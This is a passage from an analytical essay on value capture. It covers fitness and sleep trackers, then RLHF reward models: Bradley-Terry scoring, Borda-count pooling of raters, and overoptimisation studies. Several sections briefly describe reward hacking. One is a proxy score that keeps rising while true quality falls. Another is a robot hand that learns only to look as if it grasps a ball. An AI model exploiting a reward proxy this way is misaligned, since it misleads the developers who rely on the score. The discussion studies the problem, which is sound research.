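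Critics have begun to offer replacements. TaxProf Blog's *Access Lex Offers a New Ranking System Focused on Law Schools Contributions* (2026) describes a proposal from AccessLex, a legal education nonprofit, to judge schools by value added, an estimate of how much a school contributes to its students' results. Schools would not get credit for admitting people who were likely to do well anywhere, so they would gain less from using scholarships to attract applicants with high test scores. An applicant who wanted to practise immigration law would still have to find out which schools teach it well.

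## Step counters and sleep trackers

Law school applicants had practical reasons to follow the ranking, because employers and judges followed it too. People usually choose to wear a tracker, and nobody penalises them for ignoring it, so if they start to live by the number, incentives explain less of the change. Trackers are also easier to study than rankings, because researchers can hide the display, falsify the number, or give the device to people who have never used one.

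Suppose a woman who walks every evening for pleasure and health buys a step counter. She may start to enjoy the walks less. She may see a low total and conclude that she is less healthy than she thought. Or she may come to think of a healthy day as one with 10,000 steps, so that a long swim no longer counts. Only this last change is value capture, because her idea of health has changed. She can enjoy her walks less and still want the same things from them, or wrongly believe that she is unhealthy and still care about health. Most trials of trackers have measured how active people are. A few experiments have measured enjoyment or beliefs instead, and their results are easy to mistake for evidence of value capture.

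### Counting and enjoyment

In 2016, Jordan Etkin, a professor at Duke University's business school, published six experiments on enjoyment in *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification*. According to Duke University's *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, she first had 105 students spend ten minutes colouring simple shapes. Some students learned as they worked how many shapes they had finished. They coloured more shapes than the others, but less creatively, and said they enjoyed it less.

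Etkin then studied walking in a group of 95 students. She offered some of them a pedometer for the day, which all but four accepted, and told them to check it regularly. The others wore a pedometer with its display taped shut, supposedly to test its comfort. Students who could see their steps walked farther but enjoyed walking less. In a variation with 100 participants, Etkin told some of the wearers to check the display only if they wanted to, and 71 percent of them later reported checking it regularly. Participants with a visible count again walked farther and enjoyed it less, and were also less happy and satisfied at the end of the day.

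Etkin had 310 people read for eight minutes. Those who could see how many pages they had read found it less enjoyable and more like work, unless Etkin had described the reading beforehand as useful and educational. People who already read for a result seem to lose little enjoyment when someone counts that result. In a further experiment, people who had to remember an eight-digit number while reading got through less text but enjoyed it no less, so distraction does not explain the loss of enjoyment.

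Two of the reading experiments also measured reading after the counting stopped. Among 236 participants who read for another two minutes without a page count, those who had seen one earlier read less than those who had not. In a group of 66, people who had been able to check their page count were less likely to continue reading when Etkin gave them the choice. If the number of pages had become their reason for reading, they would have had less reason to continue without it. But they had also read more pages in the first eight minutes, so they may have been tired of reading.

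The experiments are good evidence that counting can make a pleasant activity feel like work, although Duke University reports only the direction of the effects, not their size. They are weak evidence of value capture, because eight minutes, or even a day, is a short time for someone's values to change, and Etkin measured enjoyment and output, not what participants thought made a walk or a book worthwhile.

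### False step counts

Zahrt, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets*, tested whether a tracker changes what people believe about their own activity. They lent Apple Watches to adults with little experience of tracking and analysed data from 162 of them. For the first week, the watch recorded steps without showing them. For the next four weeks, it showed a count. The researchers secretly lowered this count by 40 percent for some participants and raised it by 40 percent for others. The remaining participants saw accurate counts, and half of these also watched short videos about how beliefs affect health and did exercises in valuing the activity they already got.

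Participants answered five questions about whether their physical activity was adequate and good for their health. The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7.

| What participants received | People | Average change in score | Average change in actual daily steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate count | 41 | +0.29 | +211 |
| Count 40 percent too low | 40 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Count 40 percent too high | 40 | +0.14 | −275 |
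| Accurate count, videos and exercises | 41 | +0.61 | +166 |

None of the changes in actual steps was statistically significant. But people who saw counts that were too low came to think worse of their activity. After the researchers adjusted for actual activity, the change in their scores differed from the accurate group's by 0.40 points. Compared with the accurate group, they also reported eating more fatty food and less produce, their self-esteem fell by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and their resting heart rate rose by about 3.5 beats a minute.

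These results are tentative because Zahrt and colleagues designed the trial to generate hypotheses, measured many outcomes and did not correct for the number of tests. The heart rate result only just reached statistical significance. The groups also had different average scores at the start. The accurate group's average rose from 3.18 to 3.47, while the low-count group's fell from 3.73 to 3.57, which was still slightly higher. Some of the difference in how the scores changed may therefore come from both groups moving back towards a common average.

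Inflated step counts had no clear effect on beliefs compared with accurate counts. Zahrt and colleagues suggest that people who walk about 7,000 steps see little difference between that and 9,800, since both are in the high thousands but below the familiar target of 10,000. A count of 4,200, however, looks low.

The trial gives fairly direct evidence that participants' beliefs changed, but their values need not have changed. They answered questions about health using false information. Similarly, a driver with a faulty fuel gauge can be wrong about how much petrol is left without changing their idea of a full tank.

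The researchers encouraged the group that did the exercises to count housework and other everyday effort as exercise. This group's scores rose about twice as much as those of people who received only an accurate count, which also gives some reason to doubt that participants judged their activity by the displayed number alone.

A similar trial could test for value capture. Before handing out the watches, researchers could ask participants whether a day with a long swim and few steps is healthier than a day with 10,000 steps and no other exercise. They could ask again a few months later. If participants who could see their step count became more likely to choose the 10,000-step day as healthier, and those whose count was hidden did not, the display would have changed their standard for a healthy day.

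### False sleep scores

Sleep is easier to misjudge than walking because people cannot observe themselves while asleep. In *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports*, Gavriloff and colleagues (2018) had 63 people with insomnia wear a watch that appeared to measure sleep from movement. When they got up, the watch displayed invented feedback about their sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed spent asleep. The researchers randomly assigned 31 people to receive good news and 32 to receive bad news.

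By the evening, the people with bad news reported feeling less alert, by 0.79 standard deviations, and more sleepy and fatigued, by 0.55. A standard deviation measures how much people in a group typically differ from one another, and researchers usually call effects of this size medium to large. On a computer test of vigilance, however, the groups differed by only 0.12 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A study of 63 people could easily miss a small effect on performance, but the feedback seems to have changed how people felt much more than how well they could concentrate.

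Every participant received either good or bad news, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap came from bad news making people feel worse. Good news did have an effect, since people who received it improved more in mood and alertness between getting up and noon. An earlier experiment, *Misperception of Sleep can Adversely Affect Daytime Functioning in Insomnia* (Semler, 2005), found a similar effect. People with insomnia had more negative thoughts and felt sleepier after hearing that they had slept badly, although movement sensors recorded no difference in their sleep.

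A poor sleep score may affect people less if they already sleep well. In the pilot study *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, researchers showed healthy sleepers a false score, supposedly calculated from their sleep diaries. A poor score made no detectable difference to their anxiety, racing thoughts before bed or reports of how they slept. The pilot measured the following night's sleep, not daytime tiredness, so it does not directly contradict the insomnia experiments. Participants also saw only one score, whereas a tracker gives a new one every morning.

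In all three studies, researchers changed what people heard about their sleep and asked how they felt or slept afterwards. Someone who feels tired after reading a bad score has a mistaken belief about last night, and perhaps real fatigue as a result, but still thinks that good sleep is sleep that leaves them alert.

### Orthosomnia

In *Orthosomnia*, Baron, Abbott and colleagues (2017) described three patients with a strong interest in their sleep-tracker data. They coined the title word for a perfectionist quest for ideal sleep, modelling it on orthorexia, an unhealthy preoccupation with healthy eating. Rush University's *Sleep Trackers Can Prompt Sleep Problems* recounts the cases using pseudonyms.

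Ms B, who was 27, woke up feeling unrefreshed, and her Fitbit also showed poor sleep. When she spent a night in a sleep laboratory, recordings of her brain waves and heart showed plenty of deep sleep. She was frustrated and asked why her Fitbit showed that she was sleeping badly. She trusted the device over the laboratory because its data matched how tired she had felt all along. Baron and colleagues found that patients often felt tracker data matched their experience better than laboratory tests did. Ms B was probably wrong about how much deep sleep she got, since trackers at the time could not reliably tell light sleep from deep sleep, but she was still judging her sleep partly by how she felt in the morning.

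Mr R's case is closer to value capture. He was 39 and had sometimes slept badly since starting a new job. His girlfriend gave him a tracker, and he concluded from its data that he felt tired, irritable and absent-minded only after sleeping less than eight hours. He set himself a goal of at least eight hours every night, as measured by the tracker, and went to bed anxious about the figure he would see in the morning.

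This looks like application capture, since Mr R still wanted to sleep well but relied on the display to judge whether he had. However, he chose eight hours because he believed it kept him from feeling tired, so he may have valued the number only as a means. Rush University does not report a morning when he woke up rested after seven recorded hours. His reaction would help show whether the tracker had replaced his own standard, as it had if he thought of that night as a failure, but not if he was pleased and relaxed the target.

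All three patients spent more and more time in bed to raise their totals, which sleep therapists advise against. Baron told the university that trackers might count reading in bed as sleep. The patients could therefore add recorded hours without getting more rest, which is also an example of Goodhart's law. The third patient, a 69-year-old man, still benefited from his device. It helped lead to a diagnosis of sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, and he was able to stop taking sleep medication.

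In an interview with The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, Baron recalled other patients who brought in their data and were fixed on a particular number. They complained that they did not feel well and were not sleeping seven hours. A doctor would have to find out whether reaching seven hours would satisfy a patient who still felt unwell.

Nguyen's story of a couple who skipped the opera on holiday because it earned them too few steps is in one way stronger than these cases, because the couple gave up things they would normally have valued. But he heard it from a relative who was annoyed with them, and he can only guess at their reasoning. The couple, and other tracker owners who seem obsessed with steps, may also have been unusually keen on exercise before they bought the devices. In *Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification*, a series of surveys and experiments with about 8,100 people,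 Pan, Reiff and Etkin (2024) found that people prefer to track behaviour they already think is important.

### How common is it?

Estimates of how many people have orthosomnia depend heavily on the definition. In *Prevalence of Orthosomnia in a General Population Sample*, Jahrami, Trabelsi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 523 adults, most of them young women. They counted people as having orthosomnia if they regularly used a sleep tracker, had symptoms of insomnia, did not have severe general anxiety and scored high enough on a questionnaire about worry over sleep. The prevalence was 3 percent with a strict cutoff on the questionnaire, 8.6 percent with a moderate one and 14 percent with a lenient one.

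The lenient figure is a poor measure of obsession with data. Of the 83 people who met the other three conditions, 73 also passed the lenient cutoff, so this version of the definition mostly picks out people who have insomnia and own a tracker. The definition of orthosomnia requires owning a tracker, so the survey also cannot show that trackers cause it.

More recent work ties orthosomnia less closely to tracking devices. *Development of a scale for measuring orthosomnia* (Guldbrandsen, Baron and colleagues, 2025) tested a draft questionnaire on 994 people in the United Kingdom. Based on the answers, the questions fell into three groups, covering worry about sleep that interfered with the rest of life, rigid routines, and tracking. The tracking group had only two questions, too few to form a reliable scale, so the researchers dropped it. Interference and rigidity also correlated more strongly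 with each other (0.60) than with tracking (0.33 and 0.36).

Guldbrandsen and colleagues suggest that tracking may be only loosely related to orthosomnia, although they do not rule out including it. The two questions asked whether people thought a sleep app would help them sleep better. Someone could believe that without caring about scores. In a second sample of 473 people, symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder had the strongest correlation with interference, at 0.51. Some people may already have a perfectionist attitude when they start using a tracker, rather than developing it through tracking.

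In a November editorial also titled *Orthosomnia*, the psychiatrist Pham (2026) points out that orthosomnia is not an established disorder. Pham thinks doctors should ask "whether the data remain informative or have begun to govern behavior", which is close to Nguyen's distinction between using a proxy and being captured by it. Pham recommends that some patients stop checking their nightly scores for a while and pay more attention to how they feel and function during the day. The break could also help with diagnosis, because a patient who can no longer tell a good night from a bad one without the score has probably come to depend on it.

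Most people who track their sleep do not report harm. Berge, Lundekvam and colleagues (2026), in *Sleep in the age of technology*, surveyed 1,002 adults in Norway, of whom 461 had used a sleep app, usually on a smartwatch. About 48 percent of these users said they had learned a lot about their sleep, and one in six said they worried about it more. Thirteen percent thought the app had improved their sleep, and under 3 percent thought it had made it worse. These figures are for men and women together, whereas the paper's headline percentages match only the men's answers.

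Younger adults reported both good and bad effects more often. Among users aged 18 to 35, 43 percent said the app had made them give sleep a higher priority, and 24 percent said it had made them worry more. For those over 65, the figures were 12 and 5 percent. The question about priorities comes closest to measuring values, but people who now care more about sleep and people who care more about their score could give the same answer. Only about a fifth of those invited completed the survey, so its percentages may not hold for all Norwegian users.

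A 2021 Canadian survey of 1,200 people, reported in *Sleep, Health Care–Seeking Behaviors, and Perceptions* (Dion, Porteous and colleagues, 2025), had more positive results. Of the 231 respondents who had used a wearable device to monitor their sleep, nearly 45 percent felt it had helped their sleep and 4.5 percent felt it had done harm. Users slept about an hour less than non-users, but this does not show that the devices shortened anyone's sleep, because people who sleep badly have more reason to buy a tracker. Surveys like these can miss value capture, because someone who now judges sleep by the score will think the app is working whenever the score goes up.

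### More steps, and what happens afterwards

There is much more evidence that trackers get people moving than that they cause harm. In *Effectiveness of wearable activity trackers to increase physical activity and improve health*, Ferguson, Olds and colleagues (2022) combined the results of many earlier reviews and found that trackers led to about 1,800 extra steps a day, 40 more minutes of walking and about one kilogram of weight loss. Effects on blood pressure, cholesterol and quality of life were typically small and often not statistically significant.

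*Effectiveness of interventions using activity trackers and smartphone applications*, a review of trials with older adults who had health conditions, found a similar gain of 1,671 steps a day across 37 trials, but rated the certainty of this estimate as very low. Zahrt and colleagues also cite reviews in which trackers did no better than other ways of encouraging exercise, or even did worse. In their own trial, accurate counts did not increase walking. Their participants already averaged about 7,000 steps a day, compared with about 4,800 for Americans generally, and may have had less room to improve.

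An extra 1,800 steps is good for someone who sits most of the day, whatever their reason for walking. The increase does not show whether the person is using the count to become healthier or has come to care about the count itself, since either motive would lead them to walk more. The motives are easier to tell apart when raising the count would be bad for the person's health, for example when an injured runner has to choose between resting and keeping up a daily total.

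Etkin's reading experiments raised the possibility that people do less once counting stops. Longer trials of walking are more encouraging. In a review of trials with older adults, *Wearable Activity Tracker–Based Interventions for Physical Activity, Body Composition, and Physical Function* (2025), people in tracker programmes took 0.58 standard deviations more steps than people who received usual care at the end of the programme, and 0.23 more at a short-term follow-up. The follow-up figure comes from only four trials, compared with 15 for the earlier one, so the drop is a rough guide to how fast the benefit fades. Unlike Etkin's readers, though, the participants did not fall below the comparison group.

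People who choose to stop tracking tend to become less active. *Functions of Smartphone Apps and Wearable Devices Promoting Physical Activity* followed Japanese-speaking adults for six months. Among the 1,899 who stopped using their apps or devices, the share who were less active than guidelines recommend rose from 42 to 51 percent. Their average activity fell by the equivalent of more than an hour of vigorous exercise a week. They may have come to exercise for the numbers and lost their motivation when they stopped tracking. But the study did not assign people to stop at random, and an injury or a busy month at work could make someone give up both exercise and the app.

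In *The quantification paradox*, Charitsis (2019) notes that people abandon activity trackers at high rates and finds that even active users have mixed feelings about the motivation, the fun and the data. Someone who stops using a tracker because it is no longer useful is still judging it by their own goals, which is what Nguyen means by controlled use of a proxy. Others keep the device but question its readings. In *Young Adults Journey with Digital Fitness Tools*, a study based on interviews and discussions, one user doubted a watch that showed 8,000 steps on a day that had felt like 10,000. This user trusted their own sense of effort over the display, but had begun to measure that effort in steps.

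## Reward models trained on human comparisons

The owner of a step counter reads the total every evening and may come to care about it. A reward model's scores go to a training program, which uses them to adjust a language model and has no earlier standard of its own for the scores to replace. If value capture happens here, it must happen to the raters who supply the judgments, the developers who build the score, or the users who read the trained model's answers. Researchers have explained in detail how people's judgments become a single score, but they have much less evidence that anyone then adopted the score as a standard.

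### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which continues text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters, wrote instructions for them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The raters first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these. The raters then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. Each ranking yields six paired comparisons if it has four answers and 36 if it has nine.

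The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model. The training relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for turning comparisons into scores, written *r*:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters will choose each half the time. If the scores differ by 1, it predicts that they will choose the higher-scoring answer about 73 percent of the time, and if the scores differ by 2, about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. If raters choose answer A over answer B with probability *p*, the best-fitting value for A's score minus B's is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

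In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model, to stop the training from exploiting the reward model's errors. Leaving aside some extra terms, the training maximises the average of

*r* − β ln(π/π<sub>0</sub>)

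where π is the probability that the trained model gives to an answer, π<sub>0</sub> is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A smaller β allows harder training on the score.

### What one number leaves out

Suppose people ask a chatbot about their business ideas, and it can give a reassuring answer or a blunt one. Sixty percent of raters choose the reassuring answer nine times in ten, and the other 40 percent choose the blunt answer just as often.

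| Raters | How often they choose the reassuring answer | Best-fitting score gap |
|---|---|---|
| The 60 percent alone | 90% | +2.20 |
| The 40 percent alone | 10% | −2.20 |
| Everyone together | 58% | +0.32 |

The pooled rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, which gives a gap of ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. A developer would get the same gap if all the raters found the two answers about equally good and picked the reassuring one 58 percent of the time, and then it would hardly matter which answer the chatbot gave. But every rater in the example has a firm preference, and the chatbot could satisfy both groups by asking people which kind of answer they want.

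Training can then turn a small gap into a large difference in behaviour. Under the objective above, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the reassuring answer rather than the other one by exp(gap/β). If those odds are even, the trained model gives the reassuring answer 58 percent of the time when β is 1, 96 percent when β is 0.1, and 99.8 percent when β is 0.05. A model trained hard enough on the score therefore almost always gives the reassuring answer, even to the 40 percent of people who would reject it nine times in ten.

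Value capture would begin in this example if developers or users took the higher score to mean that the reassuring answer was better for everyone. So far, nobody has changed their mind, and the reward model predicts the pooled choices exactly.

### How pooling counts votes

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyzed the general effect of pooling raters' choices. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects those choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They proved that a reward model trained on choices affected by hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model flexible enough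 to assign any scores.

The rule amounts to a majority vote when there are two answers, but with three the majority's favourite can lose. Suppose the chatbot can also give a badly written blunt answer and, to keep the numbers simple, that raters always follow their own ranking. The 60 percent rank the reassuring answer first, the blunt one second and the badly written one last. The 40 percent rank the blunt answer first, the badly written one second and the reassuring one last.

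| Answer | Wins against reassuring | Wins against blunt | Wins against badly written | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Blunt | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Badly written | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The blunt answer now gets the highest score, although 60 percent of raters prefer the reassuring one. If the developer had left the badly written answer out of the comparisons, the reassuring answer would have scored highest. The result isn't obviously unfair, since no rater puts the blunt answer last, but it depends on a voting rule that the developer may not know about.

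Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60 percent falsely marked the badly written answer as better than the blunt one, the blunt answer's average would fall to 40 percent and their own favourite would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting theorists have long known about this weakness of the Borda count. A contractor who rates answers for a living has little reason to lie, but a company with a stake in the model's answers might have one.

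A comparison also leaves out how much the choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college and could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose that 80 percent of users come from richer families and lose one unit of benefit by reading about the grant, while the others gain 20. Mentioning the grant then has an average benefit of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, but four out of five users prefer an answer that omits it, so that answer gets the higher score.

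Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also found conditions under which pooling does little harm. If raters' differences act like random noise that affects every answer in the same way, the reward model still ranks the answers by average benefit. They warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could make a system cater to whoever holds the most extreme ones.

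Developers can preserve some of the disagreement in human comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In the training data, published by Anthropic, raters judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmfulness. The researchers tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 percent of these prompts. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range cut this to 13 percent in the better of two versions, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 percent.

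### Where a definition of quality enters

Ouyang and colleagues supplied much of InstructGPT's definition of quality by writing the raters' instructions and settling difficult cases, and they acknowledge that this aligned the model partly with their own preferences. The raters were doing a paid job, so their choices are a poor guide to what they would want from a chatbot at home. They agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. To save money, the researchers had only one person judge most comparisons, so the data usually could not show whether other raters would have disagreed with a particular choice.

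The wording of the instructions given to raters can affect the finished model. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and InstructGPT then hedged even on easy questions. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The researchers suspect that the reward model had learned from the raters to favour hedging. They list the answer among the model's mistakes, so their own idea of a good answer had not shifted to match the score.

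The researchers also seem to have kept a standard of quality separate from the training score. They prioritized helpfulness during training, but for the final evaluation they asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". They knew the training score left out part of their goal and checked the model against something closer to it, so they were still treating the score as a proxy.

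Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They said they were not trying to define "helpful" and "harmless", and largely let crowdworkers follow their own intuitions. When the researchers chose which workers to keep, about 20 people were supplying some 80 percent of the data. They chose mainly by how sophisticated and varied the workers' conversations were, not by how the workers rated answers. When the researchers later compared their own judgments with the crowdworkers', the two groups agreed only about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

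Bai and colleagues left the definition to crowdworkers, but their method lost some of what the crowdworkers thought. Crowdworkers could rate how strongly they preferred an answer, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally. The crowdworkers' judgments were also limited by what they had time to check. They often preferred answers with web links that did not work, although the researchers had told them that "lying isn't helpful". Someone who chose such an answer may have cared a great deal about honesty but not clicked the link.

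Another part of the definition comes from the language model that developers adapt to make the reward model. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every word and word fragment in the models' vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Of two models from the same developer, the one built on Google's Gemma 2 scored "LOVE" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama 3.2 scored "freedom" highest.

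Across the ten reward models, the underlying language model helped to explain such differences even after Christian and colleagues accounted for the reward models' positions on a standard leaderboard. Reward models don't usually score single words, and the differences might be smaller for longer answers. Still, developers who give raters the same instructions may end up with different definitions of quality because they started from different language models.

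### A model in place of people

Researchers need many human judgments to measure what happens when training optimises a score too far, and these are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised answers for the proxy score while tracking the gold score.

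The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. In one of the two methods they tested, best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score then followed the formula

*R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

where *d* is a measure of how far the answers have moved from those of the starting model, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and is back at its starting level by *d* = *a*/*b*. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000 and then tested its predictions successfully up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better gold scores.

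Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the original comparisons, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra words have stopped helping.

This is an unusually precise measurement of Goodhart's law, and it is possible only because the standard is fixed. The gold model gives an answer the same score however many similar answers it has already scored, whereas a person might get used to such answers and score them differently. The design therefore rules out value capture. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not measure the gap between people's labels and what those people want. They cite an earlier experiment in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

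Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, still use this design, with a much larger gold model. They found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as √min(ln *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* limits how far the trained model may move from the starting one. When *M* is the limiting factor, doubling the improvement means raising *M* to the fourth power, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion.

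Aouad and colleagues call their method a "real-world annotation setup", although a model supplies every label. They may mean only that they used real prompts and working language models rather than the simplified mathematical model in the first half of their paper. But the phrase suggests that using a model in place of people has become ordinary.

Some developers now skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on comparisons, using methods such as direct preference optimisation. This does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that one of Gao and colleagues' formulas also fits these methods. This study also used a model in place of people, with GPT-4 judging which answers were better.

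### What developers do now

Paired comparisons are still in use more than four years after InstructGPT and Anthropic's first assistant. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that almost everyone who trains on preference data still reduces it to a chosen and a rejected answer for the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers now also reward correct answers to mathematics problems and code that passes tests, and they often use language models as judges. Some also use written rubrics or thumbs-up clicks from users.

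Human comparisons are now most useful for questions with no right answer, such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder. A change in the raters' standard would also be hardest to notice on these questions. If raters gradually came to prefer a certain style of poem because the models kept producing it, developers would have no answer key to check for the change.

Outsiders can see little of this process. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data, worth about $500,000, in which the buyer throws out much of the first batches while working out what to ask for. Companies normally keep their instructions to raters private. OpenAI published those for InstructGPT but later deleted them, and Lambert recovered a copy. Without the instructions and the data, nobody outside a company can check whether its model reflects what it told its raters. Lambert also thinks RLHF has drifted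 from matching human preferences towards making models effective. If so, the goal has changed, but commercial competition could explain that as easily as the influence of a score.

Evaluation metrics are supposed to give developers who distrust the training score another way to check a model. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that metrics and reward models do the same thing, which is to take an answer and return a score, but that the researchers who build them seldom learn from each other. Fewer than 10 percent of the citations in either field go to the other. In one test, a small translation metric from 2022 picked the better of two translations into Chinese 86 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the much larger GPT-4o, but it did much worse than GPT-4o on translations into English.

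A second model is less useful as a check if it makes the same errors as the first. Gehrmann asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. They matched the human verdict on 70 and 74 percent of the summaries, about as often as human raters had agreed with one another. But the two models agreed with each other on 89 percent, so both must have contradicted the human verdict on about 22 percent, and using one to check the other would have missed all of those cases. If their errors had been independent, both would have contradicted the human verdict on only about 8 percent.

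Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, found a similar overlap in Anthropic's published comparisons. They studied an open reward model before and after its developers trained it on this data. In 26 percent of pairs, the trained model still gave the higher score to the answer people had rejected. The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers. Its choice matched people's choice on 86 percent of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with people both before and after training, but on only 34 percent of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed with them both times.

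Revel and colleagues conclude that the two models share an interpretation of "helpful" and "harmless" that sometimes differs from people's. The crowdworkers may have been careless in some of these cases, since Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with them. But a developer who treated every disagreement between the models and the crowdworkers as human error, and relabelled the data to match, would replace the crowdworkers' standard with the models', even if no one had changed their mind.

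### How alignment papers treat values

If working with reward models has narrowed researchers' idea of human values, their papers might show it. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and answered a fixed set of questions about each. They report how often two readers gave the same answer and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when readers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

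| Finding | Share of papers | Readers' agreement on the question | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Lets preferences stand for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% | 0.54 |
| Aims to maximise utility, a single measure of how good an outcome is | 87% | 84% | 0.37 |
| Treats values as fixed | 53% | 51% | 0.13 |

Kappa can be low even when readers mostly agree, because chance alone produces a lot of agreement when nearly all papers get the same answer. The findings on preferences and measurability are therefore fairly solid. The 79 percent figure is less certain, since readers disagreed on about a quarter of the papers. We can conclude very little from the finding that 53 percent treat values as fixed, because readers agreed on only about half of the papers.

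The choice of papers also affects the results. Smart and colleagues started from four influential works, including those on InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant, and collected papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They kept those that focused on value alignment, prioritising highly cited ones. Papers that build on RLHF are likely to use preferences and maximise a score, because that is how RLHF works. Smart and colleagues themselves call the figure for utility maximisation unsurprising. Starting from work on AI by philosophers or anthropologists would probably have produced a different sample.

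The audit gives good evidence that a narrow conception of values is common in this literature, but not that reward models caused it. Smart and colleagues did not compare what the same researchers thought before and after they began working with reward models. The conception is also much older than the technology. Lambert traces the idea of scoring choices on a single scale to the *Port-Royal Logic* (1662), which weighed outcomes by their probability. In 1947, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a single utility function can represent someone's preferences if those preferences meet certain conditions. For example, a person who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Researchers may have built reward models because they already thought of values this way.

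A paper can also leave values undefined without reducing them to preferences. Bai and colleagues said they were testing a training method, not settling what "helpful" means. They also criticised their reward model for scoring a fluent but inaccurate explanation of American presidential elections much higher than an honest admission of ignorance. They could not have called this a failure if they had thought a good answer was simply one with a high score.

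A trend that Smart and colleagues call "alignment without humans" may be a stronger sign of a changing standard. In some of the papers, researchers replaced human raters with language models because people were expensive or slow, or because the researchers considered people an unreliable source of information about their own preferences. Replacing people to save money or time need not affect anyone's idea of quality. The belief that people are unreliable is more worrying, because researchers who hold it have less reason to reconsider when people dislike a high-scoring answer.

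### Developers and their own measure

In value capture, the measure comes from outside, but OpenAI's researchers chose their raters, wrote the instructions and decided to put helpfulness first in training. If they had later come to think of quality only in terms of the resulting score, "value swamping" would be the better term, because they set the measure themselves. Developers can rewrite their instructions as soon as they notice that something is missing, whereas a law school applicant cannot change the magazine's formula. But developers may stop looking for what is missing because they remember choosing the measure for good reasons.

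The early papers show small signs of this. Ouyang and colleagues used the reward model's score to choose between versions of the model they had trained on the raters' written answers. Two of them also competed to write the best introductory prompt for GPT-3, and the winner was chosen by the reward model's score. Bai and colleagues reported that their dataset had greatly improved, as measured by their own reward models. In each case, the researchers wanted to know what people would prefer but used the score instead of asking them. Both teams did have people compare the finished models, however, and a quick automatic score is a sensible way to make minor decisions. These examples therefore show only how swamping might begin.

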